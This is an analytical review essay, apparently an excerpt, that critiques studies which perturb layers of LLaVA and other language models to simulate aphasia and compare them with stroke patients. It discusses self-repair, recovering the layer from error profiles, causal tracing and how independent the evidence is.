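On both accounts, the effect a layer map shows for a perturbed layer includes changes in what other layers do. This corresponds to a failure of pure insertion in brain imaging, because researchers can't remove one layer's work and leave the rest unchanged.

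### Why late layers stand out

When a late layer is perturbed, few layers remain after it to repair the damage. The invented numbers below follow the pattern McGrath and colleagues found, in which early changes acted almost entirely through later layers and very late ones acted only directly on the output.

| Perturbed layer | Direct effect | Change in later layers | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
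| Early | −0.1 | −2.0 | −2.1 |
| Middle | −1.0 | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| Late | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |

The middle and late layers contribute equally to the answer, but a map of total effects would show the late layer as more than three times as important. The early layer would look the most important, even though it contributes almost nothing directly.

Overall accuracy in the July data fits the early part of this pattern, since it was lowest when the researchers perturbed layer 0. Self-repair therefore doesn't make the late layers look most important for naming as a whole, but it could still distort the subtraction. If noise at layer 15 disturbs the spelling of a word, the 24 later layers might restore it, but only one layer follows layer 38. A deep phonemic cluster could therefore appear even if earlier layers contribute just as much to word forms.

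Self-repair is also one possible reason why Guan and colleagues found only a trend for semantic errors. In the July data, these errors came mainly from layers 17–29, where later layers could still compensate. However, nobody has measured self-repair in LLaVA during picture naming.

Searches for the compensating parts have also been biased towards late layers. Ahmad and colleagues point out that earlier studies judged each part by translating its output directly into logits. This method becomes less reliable further from the model's output, so those studies were bound to find mostly late compensators.

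### Working back from the errors to the layer

If every layer had a distinctive role, one should be able to infer from a model's errors which layer caused them. *Recovering Lesion Parameters from Aphasic Picture Naming Error Profiles* tested this in August 2026. The researchers perturbed LLaVA in 4,840 conditions (40 layers, 11 proportions of units from 0% to 100%, and 11 noise levels from 1.0 to 2.0). They summarised the model's answers in each condition as 166 numbers, covering the rates of error types, the length and variety of answers, token probabilities, and the similarity in meaning between answers and targets.

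They then trained a small neural network to work out the layer, the proportion and the noise level from these numbers. They used 3,389 conditions for training and 726 others for testing, and repeated the whole procedure ten times with new noise.

| | Network | Guessing at random | Always guessing layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact layer | 14.8% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Within five layers | 77.6% | 25.6% | 27.5% |
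| Within ten layers | 88.4% | 45.6% | 52.5% |

The paper gives 27.5% and 52.5% as the rates for random guessing. These rates are slightly too high because layers near either end of the stack have fewer neighbours. The network did far better than chance in any case.

The network also had no perturbed layer to find in 440 of the 4,840 conditions, because the proportion of perturbed units was 0%. If it did no better than chance on these, it identified the exact layer in about 16% of the remaining conditions and came within five layers in about 83%.

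The layers at the two ends of the model were the easiest to recognise. The network correctly identified layers 0–2 36.1% of the time and layers 36–39 19.5% of the time, compared with 10.0% for layers 3–18 and 14.4% for layers 19–35.

Most of the information about location came from details of the answers that a layer map leaves out. When the researchers gave the network only the rates of correct answers and the six error types, it found the exact layer 4.9% of the time and came within five layers 35% of the time. Its predictions were off by 12.6 layers on average, while always guessing layer 20 would be off by only 10. The predictions correlated with the true layer at 0.31, so the error rates contain a little information about depth.

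A subtraction map may still be better than guesswork. The network assessed a single condition, whereas a map averages many conditions and seeds for each layer, which can reveal differences that don't show in one condition. The seven rates also pooled nonwords with neologisms, which removes much of the phonemic contrast.

### Does it matter which layer is perturbed?

The researchers then checked whether the settings the network recovered could reproduce the original behaviour. They perturbed a fresh copy of LLaVA with those settings and compared its seven rates with the original ones. They counted a match as close if the cosine similarity was above 0.85 and the correlation above 0.90 (both measures are 1 for identical profiles). The match was close in 81.4% of the 4,840 conditions. Close matches were about as common when the network had predicted the wrong layer as when it had predicted the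 right one.

In a follow-up with another dataset, they replaced one part of the recovered settings at a time.

| Layer | Strength of the perturbation | Close matches |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered | Recovered | 79.9% |
| Random | Recovered | 62.8% |
| Recovered | Average of all conditions | 42.4% |

This comparison is the evidence for their conclusion that strength matters more than location, which they tentatively attribute to redundancy between layers. It overstates the difference because it includes the 440 conditions with no perturbation. When the strength is zero, choosing a random layer does no harm, but substituting an average strength does a lot. If all 440 matched in the middle row of the table and none did in the bottom row, the rates for the other 4,400 conditions would be about 59% and 47%. Strength would still matter more, but the gap would be 12 points instead of 20.

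A bigger problem with using this result to judge a layer map is that a close match is weak evidence about rare errors, as two invented profiles show.

| | Profile A | Profile B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | 60% |
| No response | 20% | 20% |
| Unrelated | 6% | 6% |
| Semantic | 6% | 1% |
| Nonword or neologism | 5% | 10% |
| Formal | 2% | 2% |
| Mixed | 1% | 1% |

The cosine similarity and the correlation between profiles A and B are both about 0.99, which would count as an excellent match. But the difference between non-words and semantic errors is −1 point in profile A and +9 in profile B. Two layers could therefore look nearly identical on these measures and still differ greatly on the contrast that Guan and colleagues mapped.

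Redundancy is only one possible explanation for why the layer is hard to find. The 166 numbers may leave out whatever distinguishes the layers. Adding details of the answers to the error rates roughly tripled the share of exact hits, so a richer description might raise it further. The noise may also hide differences between the layers, since scrambling any layer badly enough could produce similar nonsense even if the intact layers have different functions. The researchers tried leaving out pictures that the intact model got wrong, and using a training method that treats neighbouring layers as similar. Neither helped, but these tests don't separate redundancy from the other explanations.

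For now, the evidence supports claims about regions of depth better than claims about single layers. An estimate that is right to within five layers places the perturbation in a band of up to 11 layers, more than a quarter of the model. That is about precise enough to claim that phonemic errors are relatively common when noise enters the deeper half, but claiming that layer 31 handles word forms would need much stronger evidence.

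The location can also depend on what researchers measure at each layer. The July data pointed to layers 17–29 for semantic errors. But when Yang and colleagues compared the model with patients picture by picture in November, agreement was highest at layer 35 for semantic errors, layer 39 for nonwords and layer 15 for unrelated errors. A layer where a type of error is common may not be the layer where the model makes that error on the same pictures as patients.

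### Skipping, swapping and replacing layers

Many models tolerate losing a layer or running neighbouring layers in a different order, as expected if neighbouring layers do similar work. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, cite a 2024 study by Lad and colleagues in which deleting a middle layer or swapping it with a neighbour left 72–95% of a model's predictions unchanged. The middle layers are therefore partly interchangeable, and a difference between, say, layers 17 and 18 may not correspond to two steps in a process.

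Deleting a layer only removes its contribution, though. A layer the model doesn't need may still cause many errors when noise corrupts its output.

*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) found the same pattern in models that make predictions from tables of data, by skipping, repeating and swapping their layers. Early layers were the most sensitive, and later layers usually couldn't make up for the loss of one. Skipping a middle or late layer lowered performance, which then recovered over the following layers. One family of models also depended heavily on its final layer when predicting a number, perhaps because it had to choose between up to 5,000 possible ranges.

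Replacing layers one at a time can be a misleading test of which layers are redundant. In *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*, Wietrzykowski (2026) replaced the weights of each layer of a small 30-layer model with the average of its neighbours' weights. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by less than 10% for several layers and by more than 60,000% for layer 11. Yet setting two of the apparently redundant layers to zero together raised perplexity from about 20 to nearly a million.

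The paper's evidence is weak, because the test used only ten sentences and the figures are inconsistent. The paper gives the intact model's perplexity as 22.6, but most of its percentages imply about 18.1. This discrepancy affects its most surprising claim, that adding noise to certain layers improves the model. With noise in layer 17, the perplexity was 18.5, which is better than 22.6 but slightly worse than 18.1. The paper also lists the last layer as redundant, although noise in that layer raised perplexity to 1,289.

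A function can also be spread across all the layers. Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, looked for the weights that mattered most across several languages and set the top 1% to zero in each type of component in every layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity rose from 6.75 to almost 3.8 million. Because they chose to remove the same share everywhere, the result doesn't show that the important weights are evenly spread, but it does show that small losses throughout a model can severely damage it. A researcher who perturbs one layer at a time would miss such combined effects and could wrongly conclude that a widely distributed function is absent.

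### Locating a fact and editing it

Researchers locate functions partly to know where to change them, but research on editing facts shows that this doesn't always work. In causal tracing, researchers give a model a prompt about a fact, add noise to the name of the fact's subject, then restore the original activations one layer at a time. If restoring a layer brings back the right answer, they conclude that the layer carries the fact.

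In 2023, Hase and colleagues tested whether these layers were also the best ones to edit. They found that tracing didn't help to predict where an edit would succeed. Some layers were easier to edit than others, regardless of where tracing had located the fact.

The residual stream helps explain this. If layer 6 retrieves the fact that an athlete plays baseball, that information travels through the residual stream to later layers. An edit at layer 15 can then overrule it by adding a stronger signal for tennis, even though layer 15 had no part in retrieving the fact. Tracing identifies layers where restoring a signal brings the answer back, and these can differ from the layers where a new signal can override it.

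Later work has shown that tracing results also depend on how a model produces its answer. A model might complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" correctly by retrieving a stored fact, or by predicting a likely answer from the Swedish-sounding name. Tracing gives different results in the two cases, so averaging over them can produce a location that fits neither.

Picture naming could have the same problem. LLaVA may recognise a sheep by its shape in one drawing and depend more on the surroundings in another, and a layer map averages over both. Even if the deep cluster shows where phonemic errors begin, the best place to prevent them could be elsewhere.

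### What an average over a layer hides

Whole layers are large units. Ahmad and colleagues found that one or two neurons, in layers with thousands of others, accounted for about half of a verdict. Rushing and Nanda found that in Llama-7B, which has 11,008 MLP neurons per layer, the most helpful neuron in the last layer often repaired at least a tenth of a missing head's effect.

Random noise can easily miss a small but crucial part of a layer. Suppose that one of LLaVA's 5,120 units per layer is crucial for spelling. If researchers perturb a random 10% of the units, they will include this one in about 5 of 50 seeds. If perturbing it produces 20 extra phonemic errors each time, the average over all seeds is 2. The map would then show a small effect for the layer, even though one unit has a large effect. The results for individual seeds could reveal this, because most would be near 0 and a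 few near 20.

Averaging over layers can also hide the importance of a single layer. Garg and Beck trained a ten-layer model on number sequences and studied how it handled corrupted numbers. Switching off up to all eight attention heads in a layer hardly affected accuracy on average across the layers they tested, but the average effect could be small even if one of the ten layers were essential.

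### Tests that could separate the explanations

Several experiments could show more about the deep cluster than another map of the same kind.

Researchers could restore clean activations after a perturbation. They would run the intact model on a picture, save what each layer adds to the residual stream, and then run the model again with noise in layer 12 while holding layers 13 to 39 to their saved outputs. The final vector would be

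x′ = x + Δa₁₂ + Δm₁₂,

where x is the intact model's final vector, and Δa₁₂ and Δm₁₂ are the changes in what the layer's attention block and MLP add. If the model still produced phonemic errors, they would come directly from the output of layer 12. If the errors disappeared, they would depend on how later layers responded to the noise.

Comparing this direct effect with the ordinary effect at every layer would show how much self-repair shapes the map. If the phonemic cluster were equally strong in the middle layers when later layers could not react, self-repair would explain its deep position. This test is harder to run because many names consist of several tokens. If the model gets the first token wrong, the saved activations no longer match the text, so researchers would have to test one token at a time and supply the correct earlier ones.

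Restoring the residual stream after the perturbed layer is more useful at some token positions than at all of them, because restoring all of it would make the rest of the run identical to the intact run. Garg and Beck restored individual positions in runs with corrupted inputs. In the first layer of their ten-layer model, restoring a corrupted position had about 20 times as much effect as restoring an uncorrupted one. By layers 3–4 the pattern had reversed, and near the output almost all of the effect came from restoring the position where the model produces its answer. They found a similar shift in language models with up to 32 billion parameters.

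In LLaVA, researchers could add noise to an early layer and then restore either the positions that hold the picture or the position that produces the name. This would show the depth at which the information needed for naming moves from one to the other. If the move is complete before the deep cluster begins, noise in that cluster can't cause errors by disrupting the model's processing of the picture.

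Perturbing pairs of layers would test for redundancy. Suppose the intact model names 90% of pictures correctly, and accuracy is 85% with noise in layer 20, 80% with noise in layer 30 and 50% with noise in both. If the two losses were additive, accuracy with noise in both would be 75%. The extra loss of 25 points suggests that each layer can partly compensate for noise in the other.

If perturbing two layers together does more damage than the sum of their separate effects, that doesn't prove that one backs up the other, because accuracy may fall slowly at first and then collapse. In that case, any two perturbations of this size would do this. Gong and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by also removing other sets of heads whose loss did as much damage as losing the main ones. After each removal, they ranked all the remaining heads by how much more important each had become. A known backup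 ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time after they removed the main heads, but only 40% of the time after they removed the matched sets. A study of layer pairs would need the same kind of control, with pairs that are equally harmful when their layers are perturbed one at a time.

Testing all 780 pairs of LLaVA's 40 layers with 50 seeds at one noise setting would take about 65 days on a single GPU, at the August study's speed of about 2.4 minutes per condition. Testing only every fifth layer leaves 28 pairs, which would take just over two days. This spacing is probably fine enough, because neighbouring layers are hard to tell apart by their errors.

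Researchers could perturb the attention block and the MLP separately to reveal any opposite effects that cancel out when they perturb the whole layer. The two blocks' roles in self-repair also change with depth. McGrath and colleagues found that attention blocks did much of the compensating after changes to early layers, while MLPs did almost all of it after a change at layer 23 of 32.

This test could also help explain the garbled spelling. To continue "st" with the rest of "stethoscope", the model has to use the token it has just written, and only attention can bring in information from other positions. If noise in the deep attention blocks left the first token of each word intact but spoiled the later ones, the model would probably be losing information about a word it had already begun. The test should compare attention noise and MLP noise at equal accuracy, because the MLP in each of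 LLaVA's layers has about twice as many weights as the attention block, and the same noise level may not harm both equally.

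## Comparisons with other models and with stroke patients

Guan and colleagues found the deep phonemic cluster in one model, with one kind of noise and one task. If later transformer layers generally contribute more to word forms, a similar pattern should appear elsewhere. In the closest comparison from another group, *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), Roll, Kries and colleagues at Stanford perturbed five text-only models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, each with about 1 billion parameters.

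### Five smaller models

Each perturbation affected one weight matrix in one layer. An attention block has four matrices. Two (query and key) determine which earlier tokens are relevant, and the other two (value and output) determine what information to bring in from those tokens. The MLP has three more. Roll and colleagues set each weight in the chosen matrix to zero with a probability s of 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.

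Zeroing weights at random has nearly the opposite effect to the noise used on LLaVA. Zeroing multiplies the weights' root mean square size by √(1 − s), so at s = 75% it halves, while noise with σ = 1.1 makes it about 1.5 times as large. Zeroing mostly weakens what a matrix contributes, whereas strong noise also adds a large random signal.

The perturbed models answered 20 prompts from the Text Aphasia Battery, which tests connected-text production, word and sentence comprehension, and repetition. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked each answer for 21 symptoms, such as missing function words or drifting off topic. This produced 112,426 scored outputs, which the researchers reduced to 44,527 for the main comparisons by merging repeated runs.

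The symptoms varied with the depth of the perturbed layers. Three syntactic symptoms, including missing function words and missing word endings, peaked in the very first layers. Several semantic symptoms were concentrated in the first half of the model. Phonological and fluency symptoms, such as sound errors and false starts, peaked about 60% of the way through. Perturbing layers beyond about 70% of the model's depth had almost no effect on any symptom.

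The table compares these locations with those from the South Carolina studies, as percentages of the way from the first layer to the last.

| Study | Models | Errors of meaning | Errors of form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fridriksson and colleagues, February | LLaVA | semantic errors at 18–49% | no location given |
| Yang and colleagues, July | LLaVA | semantic errors at 44–74% | nonwords and neologisms at 72–100% |
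| Guan and colleagues, August | LLaVA | no reliable location | more phonemic than semantic errors in the deeper half |
| Roll and colleagues, May | five models of about 1B parameters | several semantic symptoms before 50% | phonological symptoms near 60% |

In studies that locate both kinds of error, errors of meaning come from earlier layers than errors of form. But this agreement depends on how neologisms are classified. Roll and colleagues count them as a semantic symptom and found them mainly in the first half of the model. In the July data, neologisms (pooled with nonwords) came mainly from the last 12 layers, a region where Roll and colleagues found almost no symptoms. Yang and colleagues wrote in July that the Stanford team had found "an analogous depth effect". Depth does matter in both studies, but the two maps have little else in common.

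The Stanford map also measures something different from a subtraction. The researchers rescaled each symptom's rate separately, so that the lowest value across the layers became 0 and the highest became 1. Suppose that phonological symptoms rise from 1% of answers in the early layers to 2% at a depth of 60%, while semantic symptoms fall from 20% to 8%. The rescaled map would show a phonological peak at 60%, although semantic symptoms would still be four times as common there.

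As with LLaVA, severity could explain part of the pattern. The same s did more damage in the early layers, so severe damage may cause missing words and unclear meaning wherever it occurs, while mild damage may cause false starts and sound errors.

In a limited test of larger models, with 7 billion parameters, perturbing one layer produced no detectable symptoms. Symptoms appeared only when the researchers perturbed several layers at once. LLaVA is larger still, yet noise in one layer can stop it from naming almost anything. This could be because the tasks differ, or because the LLaVA studies perturb all seven matrices of a layer together. But it would also be expected if later layers cope much better with a missing contribution than with a corrupted one. Many of LLaVA's errors may therefore come from the random signal that the noise adds rather than from the loss of the layer's normal function.

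### Symptoms in models and in patients

Roll and colleagues scored 6,000 samples from AphasiaBank, a collection of recorded and transcribed speech, in the same way. The samples came in equal numbers from people with five types of aphasia and from people without aphasia.

| Symptom | AphasiaBank samples | Perturbed models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
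| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |
| Off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |

Some of these differences come from the study's design. The models' rates are averages that include many perturbations of late layers, which had almost no effect. The models also chose the most probable token every time, which makes loops more likely.

The difference between people and models in how symptoms occurred together is harder to explain away. In a smaller set of texts that human experts had annotated, 33 pairs of symptoms had a correlation above 0.2 in people, but only three did in the models. Fifty of the 306 human texts fitted the researchers' rule for a classical type of aphasia, and none of the 255 model texts did.

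This result is compatible with the July one, in which Yang and colleagues matched nearly every patient, because the two studies made different comparisons. Yang and colleagues kept the best-matching run for each patient and compared only seven totals from a test of single words. Roll and colleagues compared typical perturbations on a wider range of symptoms. When they looked for perturbations that resembled a patient group, they also found some. A perturbed model can therefore produce a patient's totals even though perturbed models don't tend to break down the way patients do.

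### Do different types of aphasia depend on different parts?

Two other studies tried to reproduce particular types of aphasia. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort and leave out grammatical words, but understand speech fairly well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. If a model had separate parts for grammar and meaning, damaging them separately should produce the two types.

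In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (January 2026), Wang, Zheng and colleagues compared two kinds of model. OLMo is a dense transformer, which uses its whole MLP for every token. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has 64 small networks called experts and a router selects eight of them for each token.

The researchers trained each model on transcripts from people with one type of aphasia and ranked its experts (in OLMoE) or MLP units (in OLMo) by how strongly the training acted on their weights. They then replaced the weights of the top 0.5% to 2% with random values and gave the models a text version of the Western Aphasia Battery, a clinical test scored out of 100. A score below 93.8 counts as aphasia. The intact models scored only about 94 to 95, so even a small drop would put them below that cutoff.

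Perturbing the selected parts lowered the score more than perturbing the same number of random parts. In the dense model, the Broca and Wernicke perturbations soon had almost the same effect. In OLMoE, the Wernicke perturbation did more damage, and the gap was widest when around 2% of the model's 1,024 experts, or about 20, were perturbed.

Wang and colleagues conclude that language functions are easier to separate in a mixture-of-experts model. However, the gap they report is in a single total score, and it could mean only that the experts selected for Wernicke's aphasia are generally more important. A dissociation would require the Broca perturbation to impair some subtests more than the Wernicke perturbation does, and others less.

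Their more relevant evidence comes from measuring how much each part contributed to various points of grammar. The parts selected for the two types had very similar profiles in the dense model and more distinct ones in OLMoE. LLaVA's language model is dense, so if this result generalises, we should expect its functions to overlap considerably within each layer. But the study compared only one model of each kind, and the training data were unbalanced, with 313 Broca samples and 63 Wernicke samples.

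*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), an October study of 11 models, found similar overlap among attention heads. The models had to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. A classifier trained on patients' transcripts estimated how closely each answer resembled Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia. It also had a category for machine-like nonsense, to keep broken models from being classed as aphasic in the search.

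For each model, task and type of aphasia, the researchers switched off heads one at a time and ranked them by how much the model's answer resembled the target type. They then switched off the top-ranked heads together, adding more until the classifier's probability exceeded 50%, and restored any they didn't need. The search, which also covered aphasia in general, succeeded in 54 of 66 cases.

The heads for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia overlapped heavily. For the same model and task, the two sets shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller set, and overall the overlap was three times what chance would produce. Even when the researchers switched off single heads, the rankings for the two types had a median correlation of 0.93. Most heads that made an answer look more like one type of aphasia when switched off also made it look more like the other.

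Heads that matter for language in general would produce this result, and a subtraction is meant to remove such shared effects. For example, researchers in the same study averaged a model's activations on patients' transcripts for each of two types of aphasia, then subtracted the average for transcripts from people without aphasia. The two resulting directions were very similar, with median cosines between 0.79 and 0.90. After the researchers removed the direction common to all aphasia, the remaining parts pointed away from each other, with cosines from −0.65 to −0.41.

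Some of that opposition comes from the arithmetic, because removing what two vectors share tends to leave remainders that point in opposite directions. If the vectors have values of 10 and 8 in one region, subtracting their average leaves +1 and −1. But when the researchers added the Wernicke remainder to the models' activations, the answers became Wernicke-like for all 11 models on both tasks. Large overlap therefore doesn't rule out a small, specific difference between two functions.

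Switching off the Broca and Wernicke sets of heads damaged language on new prompts from other tasks, but only 1 of 184 scored answers showed the intended type of aphasia. This is a reason for caution about layer maps based on a single task, because a perturbation that causes phonemic errors in picture naming may cause quite different errors when the same model tells a story or completes a sentence.

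### Predicting brain damage from a model's errors

Fridriksson and colleagues made the most direct comparison with stroke patients. In February, they introduced the Brain-LLM Unified Model (BLUM), which uses a language model's errors to predict where a patient with the same errors would have brain damage. Many of the 410 patients in their database lacked the necessary transcripts or scans, so the analysis included 214 patients for picture naming and 184 for sentence completion.

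They first fitted a linear model to the patients' data for each of 24 brain regions:

damageᵣ = βᵣ₀ + Σₖ βᵣₖ eₖ.

Here damageᵣ is the share of region r that the stroke destroyed, eₖ is the share of responses that were errors of type k, and the coefficients βᵣₖ relate the two. This reverses ordinary lesion-symptom mapping, which predicts behaviour from damage. For patients not used in the fitting, naming errors explained at most 26% of the variation in damage to any region. The best-predicted region was the superior longitudinal fasciculus, a white-matter bundle connecting the front and back of the brain.

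They then put the errors LLaVA made after one layer was perturbed into the same equations, which gave a predicted pattern of damage across the 24 regions. To check the prediction, they found the five patients whose errors were most similar to LLaVA's, averaged those patients' damage, and correlated the average with the prediction. For comparison, they repeated the averaging and correlation 2,000 times for each condition, each time with five patients chosen at random.

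| | Picture naming | Sentence completion |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions tested | 1,987 | 2,228 |
| Similar patients fitted better than random ones | 67.1% | 68.3% |
| Median gain in correlation | 0.073 | 0.081 |
| Mean gain in correlation | 0.013 | 0.071 |

If similarity made no difference, the similar patients would fit better than random ones about half the time. The gains are small. For example, a median gain of 0.073 would raise a correlation of 0.60 to about 0.67. For picture naming, the mean gain is much smaller than the median, so in some conditions the similar patients must have fitted considerably worse than random ones.

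A more basic problem is that the test reveals very little about the language model. Suppose that patients with 30% phonemic errors tend to have damage to 40% of some region. If someone typed "30% phonemic errors" into the equation fitted for that region, it would predict damage of about 40%, and the five most similar patients would have about the same amount, even though no language model was involved. The researchers also fitted the final equations to all the patients, so the five used to check a prediction had also been used to produce it.

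The test requires LLaVA's error rates to fall within the range of real patients. Made-up error profiles, drawn at random from that range, would be a better control than random patients. If the made-up profiles did as well as LLaVA's, the 67% would reflect only the relationship between errors and damage in people.

The same problem affects the most striking result in the paper. Neuroscientists often distinguish a dorsal stream, an upper pathway in the brain that helps turn sounds into speech, from a ventral stream, a lower pathway that links sounds to meanings. Fridriksson and colleagues took the 200 conditions with the most semantic errors relative to phonemic ones, and the 200 with the fewest. For each condition, they subtracted the average predicted damage in the dorsal regions from that in the ventral regions. The difference was larger for the semantic group, by 0.027 in picture naming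 and 0.056 in sentence completion.

The researchers themselves caution that this split may be "inherited from the training data", because the patients' errors already follow the two streams. The equations make an even stronger conclusion possible. Each region's predicted damage is a weighted sum of error rates, so the ventral average minus the dorsal average is one too:

V = c₀ + Σₖ cₖ eₖ.

The weights cₖ come entirely from patients. If semantic errors have a higher weight than phonemic errors, replacing phonemic errors with semantic ones must raise V, whatever system produced them. The split therefore isn't evidence that LLaVA has anything like two streams.

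Fridriksson and colleagues suggest a better test, starting with patients and finding which layers, when perturbed, reproduce their errors. If patients with semantic problems consistently matched perturbations of the middle layers and patients with phonological problems matched perturbations of other layers, the layers would have some relation to human language functions.

In November, Yang and colleagues took a step in this direction by finding the perturbation that best reproduced which pictures each of 88 patients could name. They write that the best matches clustered around layer 19.7, a noise level of 1.54 and 66.7% of units, and that spurious matches would have been spread evenly over the grid. But an even spread would average layer 19.5, a noise level of 1.55 and 55% of units. If their figures are averages, as the decimals suggest, only the share of units differs much from an even spread,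 and the layer and noise figures are no evidence of clustering.

BLUM also has commercial ties. Fridriksson and a co-author, Jeff Charney, declare ownership interests in two companies, NXTLLM and ALLT.AI, which hold related patents. A US patent covers the method of predicting damage from symptoms, and Fridriksson and Roger Newman-Norlund are inventors on a further provisional application from February 2026. The July and November papers list ALLT.AI among these two researchers' affiliations but declare no competing interests. This is a reason to want a replication by people with no stake in the method, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

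### Are early layers robust or fragile?

The February and July papers report conflicting results for the same model. Layers 1–5 were relatively robust in February, but layer 0 was the most fragile in July. The difference in numbering doesn't explain the conflict, because layer 0 in July is layer 1 in February.

The settings differed in several ways. The February column below follows the paper's supplement, which describes the grid for sentence completion.

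| | February | July |
|---|---|---|
| Task | picture naming and sentence completion | picture naming |
| Share of units perturbed | 10–90% | 10–100% |
| Noise level (σ) | 0–1.9 | 1.1–2.0 |
| Average dose (σ × share of units) | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Combinations of settings | 7,200 | 4,000, each with 50 seeds |

More than half of the February noise levels were weaker than the weakest one in July. Weaker noise would make early layers look better, but it can't easily make them look better than late ones. In July, late layers already tolerated moderate noise well, so they should do at least as well with weaker noise. The gap between early and late layers should therefore shrink, not reverse. (The February paper doesn't specify which layers it compared the early ones with. If they were the middle layers, the conflict is smaller.)

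The tasks could matter. Sentence completion has only ten items and no picture, so perturbing an early layer can't disrupt visual information. Fridriksson and colleagues don't say which task their statement about early layers refers to. The perturbed weights may also have differed. The February supplement describes noise in the attention layers but adds that any weights in a layer could receive it. The July team perturbed the attention block, the MLP and the weights that rescale the layer's input, which probably did more damage at the same dose.

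Another possible explanation is that Fridriksson and colleagues removed collapsed conditions before predicting brain damage. Early layers would probably have lost the most conditions, since perturbing them mostly led to no response in July. If six of ten conditions for an early layer collapse completely and the other four give 90% correct answers, the average accuracy is 36% across all ten conditions but 90% across the remaining four. The paper doesn't make clear whether the description of the layers came before or after this step.

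The July result seems more reliable for strong perturbations. It comes from 50 seeds, and Roll and colleagues also found that early layers mattered most, using different models and a different perturbation. The South Carolina group could probably settle the question with data it already has. For each layer, the two grids have 81 combinations of noise level and proportion of units in common. Comparing the layers on only those combinations, for picture naming and before removing any conditions, would show whether the results still conflict.

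The answer also affects PRISM, because severity could more easily account for the deep phonemic cluster if the late layers were the fragile ones.

### How independent is the evidence?

In November, Yang and colleagues described PRISM's result as "reported independently". This is misleading, since everyone who wrote PRISM also worked on the February and November papers. The South Carolina studies also all use LLaVA and a similar noise procedure, and the February and July papers share a database of 410 patients. If something about LLaVA or the way the group perturbs it produces phonemic errors in the deep layers, all of these studies could find the same pattern for the same reason. Agreement between them helps check that a result is stable, but it adds much less evidence than agreement between separate groups would.

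The four smaller models in the November paper (a smaller LLaVA, two versions of Molmo and Qwen2-VL) don't fill this gap, because Yang and colleagues compared how often each model and the patients named each picture correctly, not where in the layers each type of error arose. They also draw conflicting conclusions from these runs. In the results, they write that the runs can't show whether the differences between error types depend on model size, because they used different software for the main model. In the discussion, they write that the runs establish the need for a model with 13 billion parameters.

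The study by Roll and colleagues provides the most independent evidence on depth, because its authors, models, perturbations and scoring were all different. Its results support the general claim that the kind of error depends on where the model is perturbed. They only weakly support a phonemic region in the deeper half. Phonological errors peaked at a similar depth but neologisms did not, and Roll and colleagues did not subtract one kind of error from the other. A closer replication would use another picture-naming model, perturb it in at least two ways, and test the same phonemic-minus-semantic contrast at matched accuracy.
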